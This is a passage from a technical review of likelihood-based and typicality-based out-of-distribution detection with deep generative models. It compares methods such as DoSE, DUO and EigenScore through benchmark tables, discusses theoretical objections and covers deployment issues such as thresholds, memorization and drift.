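The second measure is there because reconstruction error can fail in much the same way as likelihood. Javid and colleagues show that the average difference in error between OOD and ordinary images has two parts. The first, which is never negative, reflects how badly the model fits the OOD data. The second reflects how easy each source is to denoise, and it can be negative enough to give OOD images the lower average error. The two parts parallel KL divergence and entropy in the average log-likelihood.

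The table shows some of the methods' AUROCs. DDPM-OOD measures reconstruction error at several noise levels, and *EigenScore* (2025) measures the diffusion model's uncertainty about the clean image.

| Method | Model | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 to CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE | Glow | 0.693 | 0.752 | 0.504 | 0.520 |
| Typicality | Glow | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 |
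| WAIC | Glow | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.530 |
| Likelihood | Diffusion | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 |
| DiffPath | Diffusion | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.887 |
| DDPM-OOD | Diffusion | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 |
| EigenScore | Diffusion | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 |
| DUO | Diffusion | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 |

DoSE, typicality and WAIC are nearly tied on average, and typicality beats DoSE on eight of the 12 pairs. Such small differences could be chance. The *EigenScore* paper, which ran the same three baselines on Glow, used 500 test images from each source. At that sample size, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.016. If Javid and colleagues used similar samples, the 0.008 difference between DoSE's average and typicality's is weak evidence that either method is better.

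The detectors based on diffusion models are clearly ahead, but part of their lead may come from the models rather than the detection scores. Glow dates from 2018, and the table has no entry for DoSE with statistics from a diffusion model. Bomatter and colleagues' experiment separates the two effects better, because DoSE and SITN used the same flow-matching networks. Over their six pairs, the average AUROC was 0.581 for the likelihood, 0.751 for typicality, 0.785 for DoSE and 0.916 for SITN, so a better detection score brought a large improvement without a change of model.

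EigenScore uses 500 OOD images and 500 ordinary ones to choose its settings, an advantage DoSE did not have. DUO needs no OOD data for this. It selects the layer that best distinguishes ordinary images from rotated and upside-down copies of them, then weights its two measures using ordinary data alone. Its score of 0.876 on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is unusually high for a method without class labels, since most others score near chance. In the reverse direction, it scores only 0.657.

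No method is reliable on every pair of datasets. DUO does little better than chance on CIFAR-100 to CelebA, where DiffPath scores 0.887. But DiffPath scores only 0.328 on SVHN to CelebA, where typicality scores a near-perfect 0.994. The newer methods also differ greatly in speed. On the same graphics processor, DUO took 0.28 seconds per image and EigenScore took 9.48.

### OpenOOD and classifier-based detectors

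Much current work on OOD detection uses a different kind of benchmark, such as OpenOOD, a public collection of datasets and code built mainly for detectors that use a trained classifier. OpenOOD divides OOD datasets into near-OOD sets, which resemble the training images but contain other classes, and far-OOD sets, which differ more obviously. When the training set is CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The far sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures (close-up photographs of surfaces) and Places365 (photographs of scenes).

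By this standard, most of the pairs in the DoSE comparison are far-OOD. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in subject, colours, contrast and sharpness, so a detector can tell them apart without recognizing what an image shows. OpenOOD's near-OOD sets test whether a detector can find new classes among similar-looking images. The typicality test and DoSE scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 in both the 2020 comparison and Javid and colleagues' table, so they would be almost useless on that part of the benchmark.

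Class labels should help most on such pairs, because a classifier learns the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. A generative model trained on pixels has to predict everything in the image, and the object's class accounts for only a small part of the likelihood.

On far-OOD data, DoSE's best results are comparable to those of classifiers. *DAVIS* (2026) reports AUROCs on SVHN of 0.951 for softmax confidence and 0.962 for the energy score with one network, presumably trained on CIFAR-10, but only 0.887 for softmax confidence with another. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported between 0.91 and 0.92 for both scores, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data. DoSE's original result of 0.973 is higher than all of these, which fits the 2020 paper's claim that it performs comparably to supervised methods. The later DoSE results of 0.802 and 0.752 are well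 below them.

Kim and Yoon's experiments allow a more direct comparison on the same dataset pairs. The Gaussian mixture over ResFlow's statistics scored 0.892 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, 0.405 on CIFAR-10 to CelebA and 0.685 on CelebA to CIFAR-10. Similarity to the training images, measured with Kim and Yoon's ImageNet classifier, scored at least 0.989 on all three. The similarity score needs no labels for the training images, but it benefits from the labels in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

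Density estimation can also be competitive on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 datasets if the model works on a network's features instead of raw pixels. Järve and colleagues report that such scores match their baselines on both near- and far-OOD data when CIFAR-10 is the training set. They suspect that their density model needs more capacity to do equally well on the 200 classes of ImageNet-200.

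## Objections to typicality as a criterion

Typicality tests assume that an input can have a high density even though the source almost never produces it. Two papers dispute that this explains why likelihoods fail on images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the trained models are at fault because they give high density to images that should have none. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the true density would not identify anomalies, because its values depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

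### No score works against every source

Zhang and colleagues begin with a limit on all detectors that judge one input at a time. Such a detector reduces an input x to a score φ(x), which may use perfect knowledge of the ordinary distribution P. Because many different inputs have the same score, one can construct a second distribution Q in which every score is exactly as common as under P, although the inputs that produce those scores differ. At any threshold, the detector flags the same fraction of Q as of P, so it does no better than random guessing.

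Their illustration uses a two-dimensional standard Gaussian with its log density as the score. To sample from Q, they draw a point from the Gaussian and flip the sign of its second coordinate if the two coordinates have opposite signs. To sample from R, they draw a point from the Gaussian and move it to the diagonal without changing its distance from the origin. Both operations leave the log density unchanged, so the score cannot distinguish Q or R from the Gaussian. A detector designed for Q could flag points whose coordinates have the same sign, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A detector designed for R could flag points on the diagonal and would make practically no errors, because a Gaussian draw almost never lands exactly there.

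Larger batches don't help a test that uses only the log densities, since 100 draws from Q have the same joint distribution of log densities as 100 draws from P. DoSE has a similar limit because it uses three or five statistics, and a source can differ from the training data in many other ways while those statistics keep typical values.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which OOD sources matter before they compare detectors. This applies equally to plain likelihoods, likelihood ratios and typicality, so it doesn't favour any of them. The result behind it also describes a worst case, and real OOD data may look nothing like the worst-case distribution Q.

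### Could CIFAR-10 contain a house number?

Zhang and colleagues also object more specifically on the basis of a distribution's support, which is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. House numbers can have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution only if they lie in its support. Zhang and colleagues would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples, though they admit that nobody can test this assumption. If it holds, the true density of house numbers is zero, and Bishop's rule with a perfect model would separate the two datasets without error.

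Zhang and colleagues call the opposing view the typical set hypothesis. It holds that relevant OOD sources can lie where the ordinary distribution has high density but little total probability, which requires the supports of the two distributions to overlap. They derive two consequences that they consider implausible for these datasets. The first is that no detector could separate the datasets perfectly, even with exact knowledge of the ordinary distribution.

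The second objection is that a wrong model could detect OOD inputs better than the right one. If p is the true ordinary density and r is the density of an OOD source that covers the whole input space, a model with density proportional to p(x)/r(x) ranks inputs optimally, provided this ratio has a finite integral. To demonstrate the effect, Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The second model fit new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the first, but detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

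Neither consequence is strong evidence against overlap. If one CIFAR-10 image in a million were a house number, perfect separation would be impossible, but the best detector could still have an AUROC of 0.9999995. A wrong model can also beat the right one whenever the detector ignores the OOD distribution, as with the two overlapping normal distributions in Li and colleagues' example. The simpler argument against overlap is more convincing. The people who collected CIFAR-10 were looking for animals and vehicles, so there is little reason to think their procedure would ever yield a cropped house number.

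The objection also depends on whether the typical set is the model's or the data's. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input lies in the model's typical set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that later authors applied the idea to the data's typical set instead. A trained model can give images of house numbers high density but almost no total probability, regardless of the true distribution.

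### One of many small sets

Even if the supports overlap, Zhang and colleagues see no reason to prefer the typical set. Other sets are also small and contain nearly all the probability, which is the usual justification for using the typical set.

One objection uses the example of a long string of independent binary symbols, each 1 with probability 75%. The typical set consists of strings with close to 75% ones, so it excludes the all-ones string, even though that string is the most probable. Replacing a typical string with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. With 100 symbols, for example, the all-ones string is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the typical string of 75 ones followed by 25 zeros. If exclusion from the typical set justifies flagging the all-ones string as out-of-distribution, exclusion from the new set equally justifies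 flagging the string that was replaced.

The typical set differs from such alternatives in that its members have similar probabilities per symbol, but Zhang and colleagues argue that there is no reason to want this property for OOD detection. One possible defence is that a detector that uses only the number of ones cannot build the new set, because it must treat all strings with 75 ones alike. A count of 75 is the most common, and a count of 100 is extremely rare. This reasoning, which underlies DoSE, justifies flagging the all-ones string once the statistic is chosen, but the choice of statistic still needs justification. A designer who counts ones is in effect assuming that an OOD source is more likely to produce uniform strings than one particular string with an ordinary count.

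### How small an error suffices

If house numbers should have zero density, a model must be badly wrong about them even though it generates convincing images. Zhang and colleagues show that such an error requires misplacing very little probability. In their example, an ordinary source produces 10^6 different images with equal probability, and an OOD source produces 10^4 others. A perfect model gives each ordinary image a probability of 10^−6, or a log-likelihood of −13.8155. A second model moves 1% of the total probability to the OOD images, split equally among them.

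| | Perfect model | Model with 1% moved |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each ordinary image | 10^−6 | 0.99 × 10^−6 |
| Probability of each OOD image | 0 | 10^−6 |
| Log-likelihood of ordinary data | −13.8155 | −13.8255 |
| AUROC of the plain likelihood | 1 | 0 |

The second model assigns every OOD image a higher probability than any ordinary one, though 99% of the images it generates are ordinary. If the OOD source has only 100 images, moving 0.01% of the probability to them is enough to produce this ranking, and the log-likelihood falls only to −13.8156.

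A model that gives 1% of its probability to house numbers loses only about 0.01 natural-log units per CIFAR-10 image, which would be too small to notice in practice. Spread over the image's 3,072 values, the loss is about 0.000005 bits per dimension, whereas the 2018 Glow's results on training and held-out photographs differed by 0.078. The probability given to house numbers could also be far smaller than 1%. That Glow model's KL divergence from SVHN is at least about 1,020 bits, so if it distributed its probability among house numbers in the same proportions as SVHN does, it would generate one at most once in 2^1,020 draws. Removing that probability would improve the training likelihood by practically nothing.

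The explanation requires the OOD images to occupy much less volume than the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible because there are many more ways to fill an image with texture than to leave it smooth. Low volume goes with low entropy, so this is close to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's explanation. It also resembles the typicality account, in which a small region has high density but almost no probability, but the two differ on whether the true distribution has such a region or only the model does.

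One experiment supports the view that the reversal, in which OOD images receive higher likelihoods than ordinary ones, is a fault of the models. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ with an added penalty that lowered the probability of OOD images without reducing the likelihoods of ordinary images. The same type of model can therefore fit the ordinary data equally well without the reversal, but standard training doesn't produce such a model. The penalty was applied using OOD images during training, so it isn't a remedy for OOD sources that nobody has anticipated.

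### Typicality tests as corrections

Zhang and colleagues accept that typicality tests can work, but argue that they do so by correcting for a known model error. If a model assigns too high a likelihood to some OOD images, their scores are far from the training average, and a two-sided test flags them. A density estimate fitted to the training likelihoods, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a simplified version of DoSE, does the same more flexibly. The benchmark results fit this explanation as well as they fit the original one. The explanation also suits the practical version of the 2019 test, which measures distance from the training average whether or not that average equals any distribution's entropy.

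The typicality score takes an absolute value, so it can rank inputs differently from the log-likelihood. The objection that it is no better than chance whenever the log-likelihood is no better than chance therefore goes too far. The argument for it is that Ĥ, the training average, is a constant, so the scores are only shifted and scaled log-likelihoods.

The claim is true if ordinary and OOD log-likelihoods have the same distribution, as with Q and R above. It is not true merely because the AUROC is 0.5. Let both sets of log-likelihoods be normally distributed with the same mean, and let the OOD standard deviation be s times the ordinary one. By symmetry the plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.5 for any s. The typicality score ranks a random pair correctly when the OOD value is further from the mean, which has probability

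(2/π) arctan(s)

| OOD spread relative to ordinary spread | Likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.295 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.205 |

The typicality score can therefore be much better or much worse than chance when the likelihood is exactly at chance. The claim also fails when the likelihood is worse than chance. In the 2020 comparison, the likelihood scored 0.064 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, while typicality scored 0.870. Zhang and colleagues themselves rely on this kind of improvement when they describe the test as a correction.

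### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh suppose that the designer knows the true density exactly, so there is no model error. They require that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, a detector's output should not depend on how the object is represented. For example, it should be the same whether a point in the plane is given in Cartesian or polar coordinates. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because one can convert the new coordinates back to the old ones before applying it, but a density does not, because changing coordinates divides it by the amount of local stretching.

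As a one-dimensional example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that small values look the most unusual. One can record the same objects by x² or 4x³/3 instead, and both conversions are invertible.

| Recorded value | Density, in terms of the original x | Objects with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | Those with small x |
| x² | 1 | None |
| 4x³/3 | 1/(2x) | Those with large x |

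Le Lan and Dinh prove that both effects are possible in any number of dimensions under weak conditions. To make a density uniform, they replace each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it. The log density is then zero everywhere and so is the entropy, so every batch of any size passes the typicality test. To impose a chosen ranking s(x), they replace only the last coordinate with the integral of p/s along it. The density in the new coordinates is then exactly s(x).

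Fixing the distribution in advance, as flows do with Gaussian noise, doesn't help in two or more dimensions. For any two points, some continuous invertible map exchanges their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map converts a small region around the points to a uniform distribution and rotates the region's inner part by half a turn. The rotation fades to zero towards the region's edge and preserves volumes.

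The results of tests on a flow's noise vector, such as the annulus test and SITN, therefore depend on which of many equally accurate flows training happens to find. Composing a perfect flow with a map of this kind gives a second perfect flow with the same density for every image, but an image that had typical noise in the first flow can have atypical noise in the second. DoSE's separate terms for noise and stretching also change, although their sum does not.

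Le Lan and Dinh give a visual example that needs no unusual coordinates. They generated 15,625 coloured pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one in 1,000 was white and one in 10,000 was dark grey. The black pixels were spread over a volume of colours 1,000 times as large as that of the white ones, so both had a density of about 10^−3. The dark grey pixels had a density of 10^−4. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but a density threshold or a typicality test would flag only the dark grey ones.

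A likelihood ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Bishop's rule can also be seen as a ratio, with an unstated background density that is uniform in whatever coordinates the designer uses. Le Lan and Dinh prefer to state the background explicitly, though they concede that this requires guessing how anomalies are distributed.

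The argument does not carry over directly to discrete data, because an invertible relabelling leaves the probability of each item unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh note that choices such as how to split text into units are similarly arbitrary. But PixelCNN assigns probabilities rather than densities to images with discrete pixel values, and it shows the same reversal as Glow, so a poor choice of continuous coordinates can't be the whole explanation.

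### The same problem in DoSE

DoSE estimates a density over the values of a statistic, which adds a second choice of coordinates. Morningstar and colleagues' KDE formula works for any statistic, so it can be applied to q(x) instead of log q(x). These two contain the same information and rank inputs in the same order. The following derivation, which is not from any of the papers, shows that the resulting detectors can still classify the same input differently.

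Let t = log q(x), and let f(t) be the density of t among ordinary inputs. The density of v = q(x) = e^t is then

g(v) = f(t) / (dv/dt) = f(t) e^(−t)

so that

log g(v) = log f(t) − t

The score based on q equals the score based on log q minus the log-likelihood t. If t is normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², the score based on log q is highest at t = m, and the score based on q is highest at t = m − σ². For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, σ² is 1,536 and σ is about 39, so switching from log q to q lowers the log-likelihood that counts as most normal by about 39 standard deviations.

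| Log-likelihood of the input | Score from log q | Score from q |
|---|---|---|
| 40 above the mean | −0.5 | −40.5 |
| 100 below the mean | −3.3 | 96.7 |

The table omits constants shared by both inputs. The first detector rates the first input as more ordinary than the second input, but the second detector rates it as much less ordinary. Over the range where ordinary data lie, −t dominates the score from q, so the detector mostly flags inputs with high likelihoods.

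These are exact densities, which a KDE approaches with enough data and a suitable bandwidth. In practice nobody would fit a KDE to q for images, because its values are too extreme for ordinary computer arithmetic. But people use log q because it is convenient and familiar, and the idea of a "rare value" does not require it. Unlike a change of units, a nonlinear transformation of the statistic can change the ranking.

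Using ranks would remove this second dependence. A detector could measure the share of ordinary inputs with a lower likelihood than the test input and flag the input if this share is near 0 or 1. The result would be the same for q and log q, but it would still depend on the coordinates of x, since changing them can change the order of the likelihoods.

### The dispute over supports

Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot move a point into the support of the ordinary distribution. If house numbers have zero density in one coordinate system, they have zero density in all of them, so ordinary images always rank higher. Le Lan and Dinh assume instead that the density is positive everywhere, as it is in most deep density models. They note that adding even slight Gaussian noise to a dataset makes its density positive over the whole pixel space. Because intuition about high-dimensional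 densities has failed before, they advise scepticism about the claim that the supports are disjoint.

With noise, the two distributions are no longer strictly disjoint, but their overlap can be negligible. Suppose that, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, a house number is at a distance of 5 from the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph, an average difference of about 23 brightness levels out of 256. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to both, the noisy house number's log density is lower than the noisy photograph's by about 5²/(2 × 0.01²), or 125,000 nats, which is 59 bits per dimension.

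Only an extreme change of coordinates could reverse this gap. In Dauncey and colleagues' experiment, changing the colour format altered log-likelihoods by at most 1.76 bits per dimension. The usual choices of image format would therefore hardly matter if the model were nearly perfect and the sources were well separated. Existing models have gaps of about one bit per dimension, often in the wrong direction, so the choice of format can decide the ranking. The two objections are thus compatible in practice, because the dependence on coordinates becomes serious when the model is inaccurate.

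### What trained models show

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the white-noise test, asked in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) whether typical sets or badly calibrated models were to blame when OOD images receive higher likelihoods than ordinary ones. They noted that some energy-based models give the usual OOD images lower likelihoods, as Bishop's rule requires, which suggests that the reversal is not simply a property of the data. However, their experiments indicated that these models' densities can also be inaccurate away from the ordinary data, so ranking the images correctly doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

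Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson traced the error to the design of flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Each layer of RealNVP or Glow changes some pixels x by a shift t and a scale s, which a network computes from the others:

y = (x + t) · e^s

The log-likelihood includes the sum of the s values, so training favors large ones. But a large s also magnifies y, which makes the noise vector improbable unless −t is close to x. An image therefore scores highly if the network can predict its pixels accurately from the rest.

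Predicting that a pixel surrounded by black pixels is also black works equally well for clothing and handwritten digits. Kirichenko and colleagues visualized this in a RealNVP trained only on FashionMNIST, which accurately predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits. They also divided images into top and bottom halves, which should make neighbouring pixels much less useful for prediction. The first layer then stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top, which also worked for digits.

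Restricting the capacity of these networks improved detection of MNIST. Flows could also separate two datasets when Kirichenko and colleagues trained them explicitly to do so. These results support Zhang and colleagues' view that architecture and training produce the high likelihoods. They don't establish the true density, which the typicality test doesn't require.

More training does not reliably reduce the error. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) compared partially trained Glow models with the same models after 250 epochs, mostly using Dauncey and colleagues' layer-wise gradient score. The table lists some of their AUROCs for single images.

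| Dataset pair | Partly trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (10 epochs) | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.865 (100 epochs) | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.541 (100 epochs) | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 to ImageNet32 | 0.589 (100 epochs) | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 to SVHN | 0.895 (40 epochs) | 0.999 |

Partial training helped on most pairs, but the last two rows are clear exceptions. The best stopping point also varied between training sets, and a designer without OOD data would not know when to stop. For example, with the plain likelihood, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from German traffic signs fell from 0.631 after 50 epochs to 0.550 after full training.

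Montazeran and Köthe attribute the decline in detection during training to overlap between the supports of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. They cite the proof that a wrong model can outperform the true density at detection. Neither of their models is the true density, so the experiment can't confirm that overlap is the cause. Detection could also get worse during training if the supports were disjoint, because maximum likelihood does not directly penalize small errors outside the support of the training distribution. The results show that a better fit to ordinary images does not reliably mean better detection.

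### Likelihoods of features instead of pixels

The plain likelihood can work well if the model is trained on features of images instead of their pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) passed each image through an encoder, a network already trained to turn images into feature vectors. They then trained a diffusion model on the features of ordinary images and flagged inputs whose features had low likelihoods. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, but the likelihood was effective at distinguishing the two datasets when the model used features from a CIFAR-10 classifier.

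A larger test used ImageNet as the ordinary data and four OOD datasets, including iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. The table shows how much the AUROC of the same likelihood method depends on the encoder.

| Encoder | Encoder training | Average of four OOD datasets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | With class labels | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| DINOv2 | Without labels | 0.932 | 0.993 |
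| DINO | Without labels | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| MAE | Without labels | 0.638 | 0.414 |

With ViT features, the likelihood was slightly better than the energy score, which averaged 0.949. With MAE features, the likelihood did worse than chance on iNaturalist, so the reversal can occur in feature space too. A method based on distances to the nearest training features scored 0.480 on the same test, which suggests that the features were the main problem. The choice of encoder also mattered for detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue after training only on healthy tissue. The likelihood scored 0.894 with an encoder trained on microscope images of tissue and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs.

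Each encoder in the table still produces 768-dimensional features. In a standard Gaussian of that dimension, the log-likelihood at the centre is about 20 standard deviations above the average. Yet a one-sided rule worked well with the better encoders, so high dimension alone does not make the rule fail. It fails only if the OOD data also fall in regions of unusually high density, and here they mostly did not.

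Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed. They trained density models with randomly chosen settings on DINOv2 features, and the models that fitted ordinary features better also detected OOD images better. Montazeran and Köthe's pixel models did not show this pattern. Both results fit Le Lan and Dinh's argument that the representation needs justifying. But besides changing coordinates, an encoder discards information that its training did not reward. What the density model can detect therefore depends on which differences between images the encoder learned to keep. ViT and DINOv2 learned this from larger collections than the ordinary dataset, whereas DINO and MAE learned it from the ordinary dataset itself.

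### What ordinary data can teach a detector

Even if the supports are disjoint, no finite amount of training data is guaranteed to solve the problem, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Their learner can draw any finite number of ordinary examples and use any rule, but it gets no OOD data. In one of their constructions, the correct rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except a single unknown point, where the OOD data are. Ordinary examples don't reveal which point it is.

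They also show that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for all pairs of sources with disjoint supports, where α is the share of new inputs that are OOD. If α is 10%, the bound is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%, so any guarantee would be at most one percentage point better. Zhang and colleagues' assumption therefore explains how a perfect model would succeed, but does not ensure that such a model can be learned.

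Stronger assumptions make detection learnable. If the designer knows that OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from the ordinary support, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It then never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms decline as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the supports are disjoint and the ordinary density is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. The density must then be low near the edge of its support, so detection is guaranteed to be learnable with Bishop's rule, which estimates the density and accepts only regions where it is high enough.

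The guarantees are of little direct use for pixels because they may require far too many examples. Splitting the range of each of 3,072 pixel values in half already gives 2^3,072 cells, and no dataset could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Distance and smoothness also depend on the coordinates, so a gap between two sources may be wide in an encoder's features and narrow in pixels. A designer who relies on either condition therefore makes an assumption about the OOD data in a particular representation.

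## Using these detectors in practice

To use the typicality test or DoSE, a designer needs a generative model of the ordinary data and a sample of ordinary data that the model was not trained on, and must choose a tolerable false-alarm rate. Without OOD examples, the designer can set the false-alarm rate but cannot measure the miss rate.

### Memorized training data

DoSE compares new inputs with the training data, which works only if the model scores fresh ordinary data the same way it scores training data. Morningstar and colleagues found that both their VAEs and their Glow models memorized training data heavily unless they intervened, so fresh ordinary images got different scores from training images. If memorization raises the log-likelihoods of training images by one standard deviation, a two-sided threshold that flags 5% of training images will flag 17% of fresh ones.

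Choosing the threshold on validation images restores the intended false-alarm rate, but the density estimate still peaks at the log-likelihoods of the training images. OOD images with log-likelihoods near that peak would look more normal than new in-distribution images.

To check for memorization, Morningstar and colleagues set aside 10% of the training examples and computed the expected calibration error. This measure was designed to compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy, but here it measures how well the scores of the held-out examples agree with those of the training examples. For example, if a threshold flags 10% of the training images but 25% of the held-out ones, the model has memorized training data.

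Their remedies change how the model is trained. For Glow, they added a penalty on the squared weights and tried strengths between 0.001 and 0.1. Strengths of 0.05 and 0.1 limited memorization without making the generative model worse. For VAEs, they spent the first epoch training the decoder on hidden vectors drawn from the prior. They also multiplied the KL term of the training loss by a factor β, which started at 100 and halved every three epochs, falling below 1 after 21 of the 50 epochs. The large initial β keeps the encodings close to the prior early in training. With these measures, the calibration error was typically around 1%.

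The remedies are awkward for a method meant to work with any existing model unmodified. A simpler option is to fit the density estimates to held-out data, as Bomatter and Gouk did for brain recordings. The threshold should then come from a second held-out sample. A KDE centers a kernel on each point it is fitted to, which inflates that point's score, so a threshold based on the same points would flag too many new inputs.

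### Thresholds and base rates

A small held-out sample gives an unreliable threshold. With 5,000 ordinary images and a target of 1%, the real false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Medical datasets are often much smaller. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a flow-based detector trained on 294 brain scans and evaluated on 75. If a hospital flagged every scan that scored below the lowest of 75 ordinary ones, the false-alarm rate would average 1.3% but could easily be between almost zero and 5%.

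Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ordinary ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

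The detector is still useful when 1% of inputs are OOD, because it lowers that share to about 0.1% (ten of the 9,415 inputs that pass). But somebody has to handle 585 alarms. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same 90% of OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The AUROC doesn't show whether the detector can do this, because it averages over all thresholds.

Repeated checks make false alarms even more common. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a successful robot run as correctly classified only if the failure detector never raises a warning during it. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent steps, 63% of successful runs will trigger a warning. The real figure would be lower because consecutive steps resemble each other. Even so, the designer should calibrate the threshold on whole runs.

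### Mixed batches and drift

A batch test gains little when inputs from different sources are mixed. If 1% of inputs are OOD and arrive at random, 78% of batches of 25 contain no OOD inputs, and most of the others contain only one. Morningstar and colleagues reject the batch test for practical use partly for this reason.

Batches of ordinary data can also cause false alarms if their inputs are related, such as 25 image slices from one patient. The usual bootstrap draws inputs independently, so it underestimates how much the averages of such batches vary. With a correlation of 0.2 between inputs, the average of 25 has 2.4 times the standard deviation it would have if they were independent, and a test designed for a 1% false-alarm rate has a rate of 28% instead. Resampling whole patients instead of single slices would avoid this.

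A batch test is better suited to gradual drift, which affects every input. If a dirty camera lens lowers the average log-likelihood of ordinary images by a tenth of a standard deviation, the change is too small to detect in a single image, but the average of 1,000 images is 3.2 standard errors too low. Larger drift also causes more false alarms when inputs are tested one at a time. A two-sided threshold set for 1% false alarms flags 2% of ordinary inputs after a shift of half a standard deviation and 6% after a shift of one standard deviation.

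The designer must decide whether such changes should count as OOD. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* treats scans of the same type from another imaging centre as in-distribution, and simulated head movement, added noise and other types of scan as OOD. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a model to handle data from a different hospital rather than reject it.

Refitting the detector to recent inputs corrects for harmless drift but can also make it accept OOD data. For example, suppose 50 of 5,000 recent inputs are OOD and their log-likelihoods cluster tightly at five standard deviations from the mean. A KDE fitted to all 5,000 has about the same density there as at 2.5 standard deviations, a distance that about 1% of ordinary inputs exceed, so values that were practically impossible are now borderline. Before adding recent inputs to the reference data, a person should therefore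 check a sample of them.

### Changes of meaning

A new class of object may leave all the statistics unchanged if its textures and colours are familiar, which would explain why DoSE barely beats chance at detecting CIFAR-100 images when trained on CIFAR-10. DoSE can also flag images that look ordinary, such as mirrored faces. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, Morningstar and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.985 on mirrored faces for the two versions of DoSE. The detector may have picked up small asymmetries in how the photographs were lit, cropped or processed.

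Li and colleagues argue that a detector needs a representation that keeps only the differences that matter to the user. In their example, a dataset has 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat's. A one-sided rule would treat dogs as far more suspicious than cats, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals. DoSE would learn that both probabilities are common, but it could still miss a horse if the model gave the horse one of those probabilities.

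### Computing cost

Both methods require a generative model in addition to the system they protect. Morningstar and colleagues trained each Glow model for 250 epochs. DoSE needs only one generative model, whereas WAIC needs an ensemble. Evaluating the KDEs takes far less computation than running Glow, since each input requires only 135,000 kernel evaluations with 45,000 training images and three statistics. Gradient methods also need a backward pass through the network for each input.

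Modelling the features of an existing encoder takes much less compute than modelling pixels. Ding and colleagues trained their diffusion model on ImageNet features in about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and it then scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. These figures exclude the encoder's running time, but a system that already uses the encoder has to run it anyway.

The amount of computation a detector needs can determine whether it is practical for a robot that has to react while it moves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that existing OOD detectors are hard to apply directly to robots whose actions come from a diffusion model, because of the repeated denoising steps. This difficulty influenced the design of the paper's own failure detector.

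### The July 2025 critique

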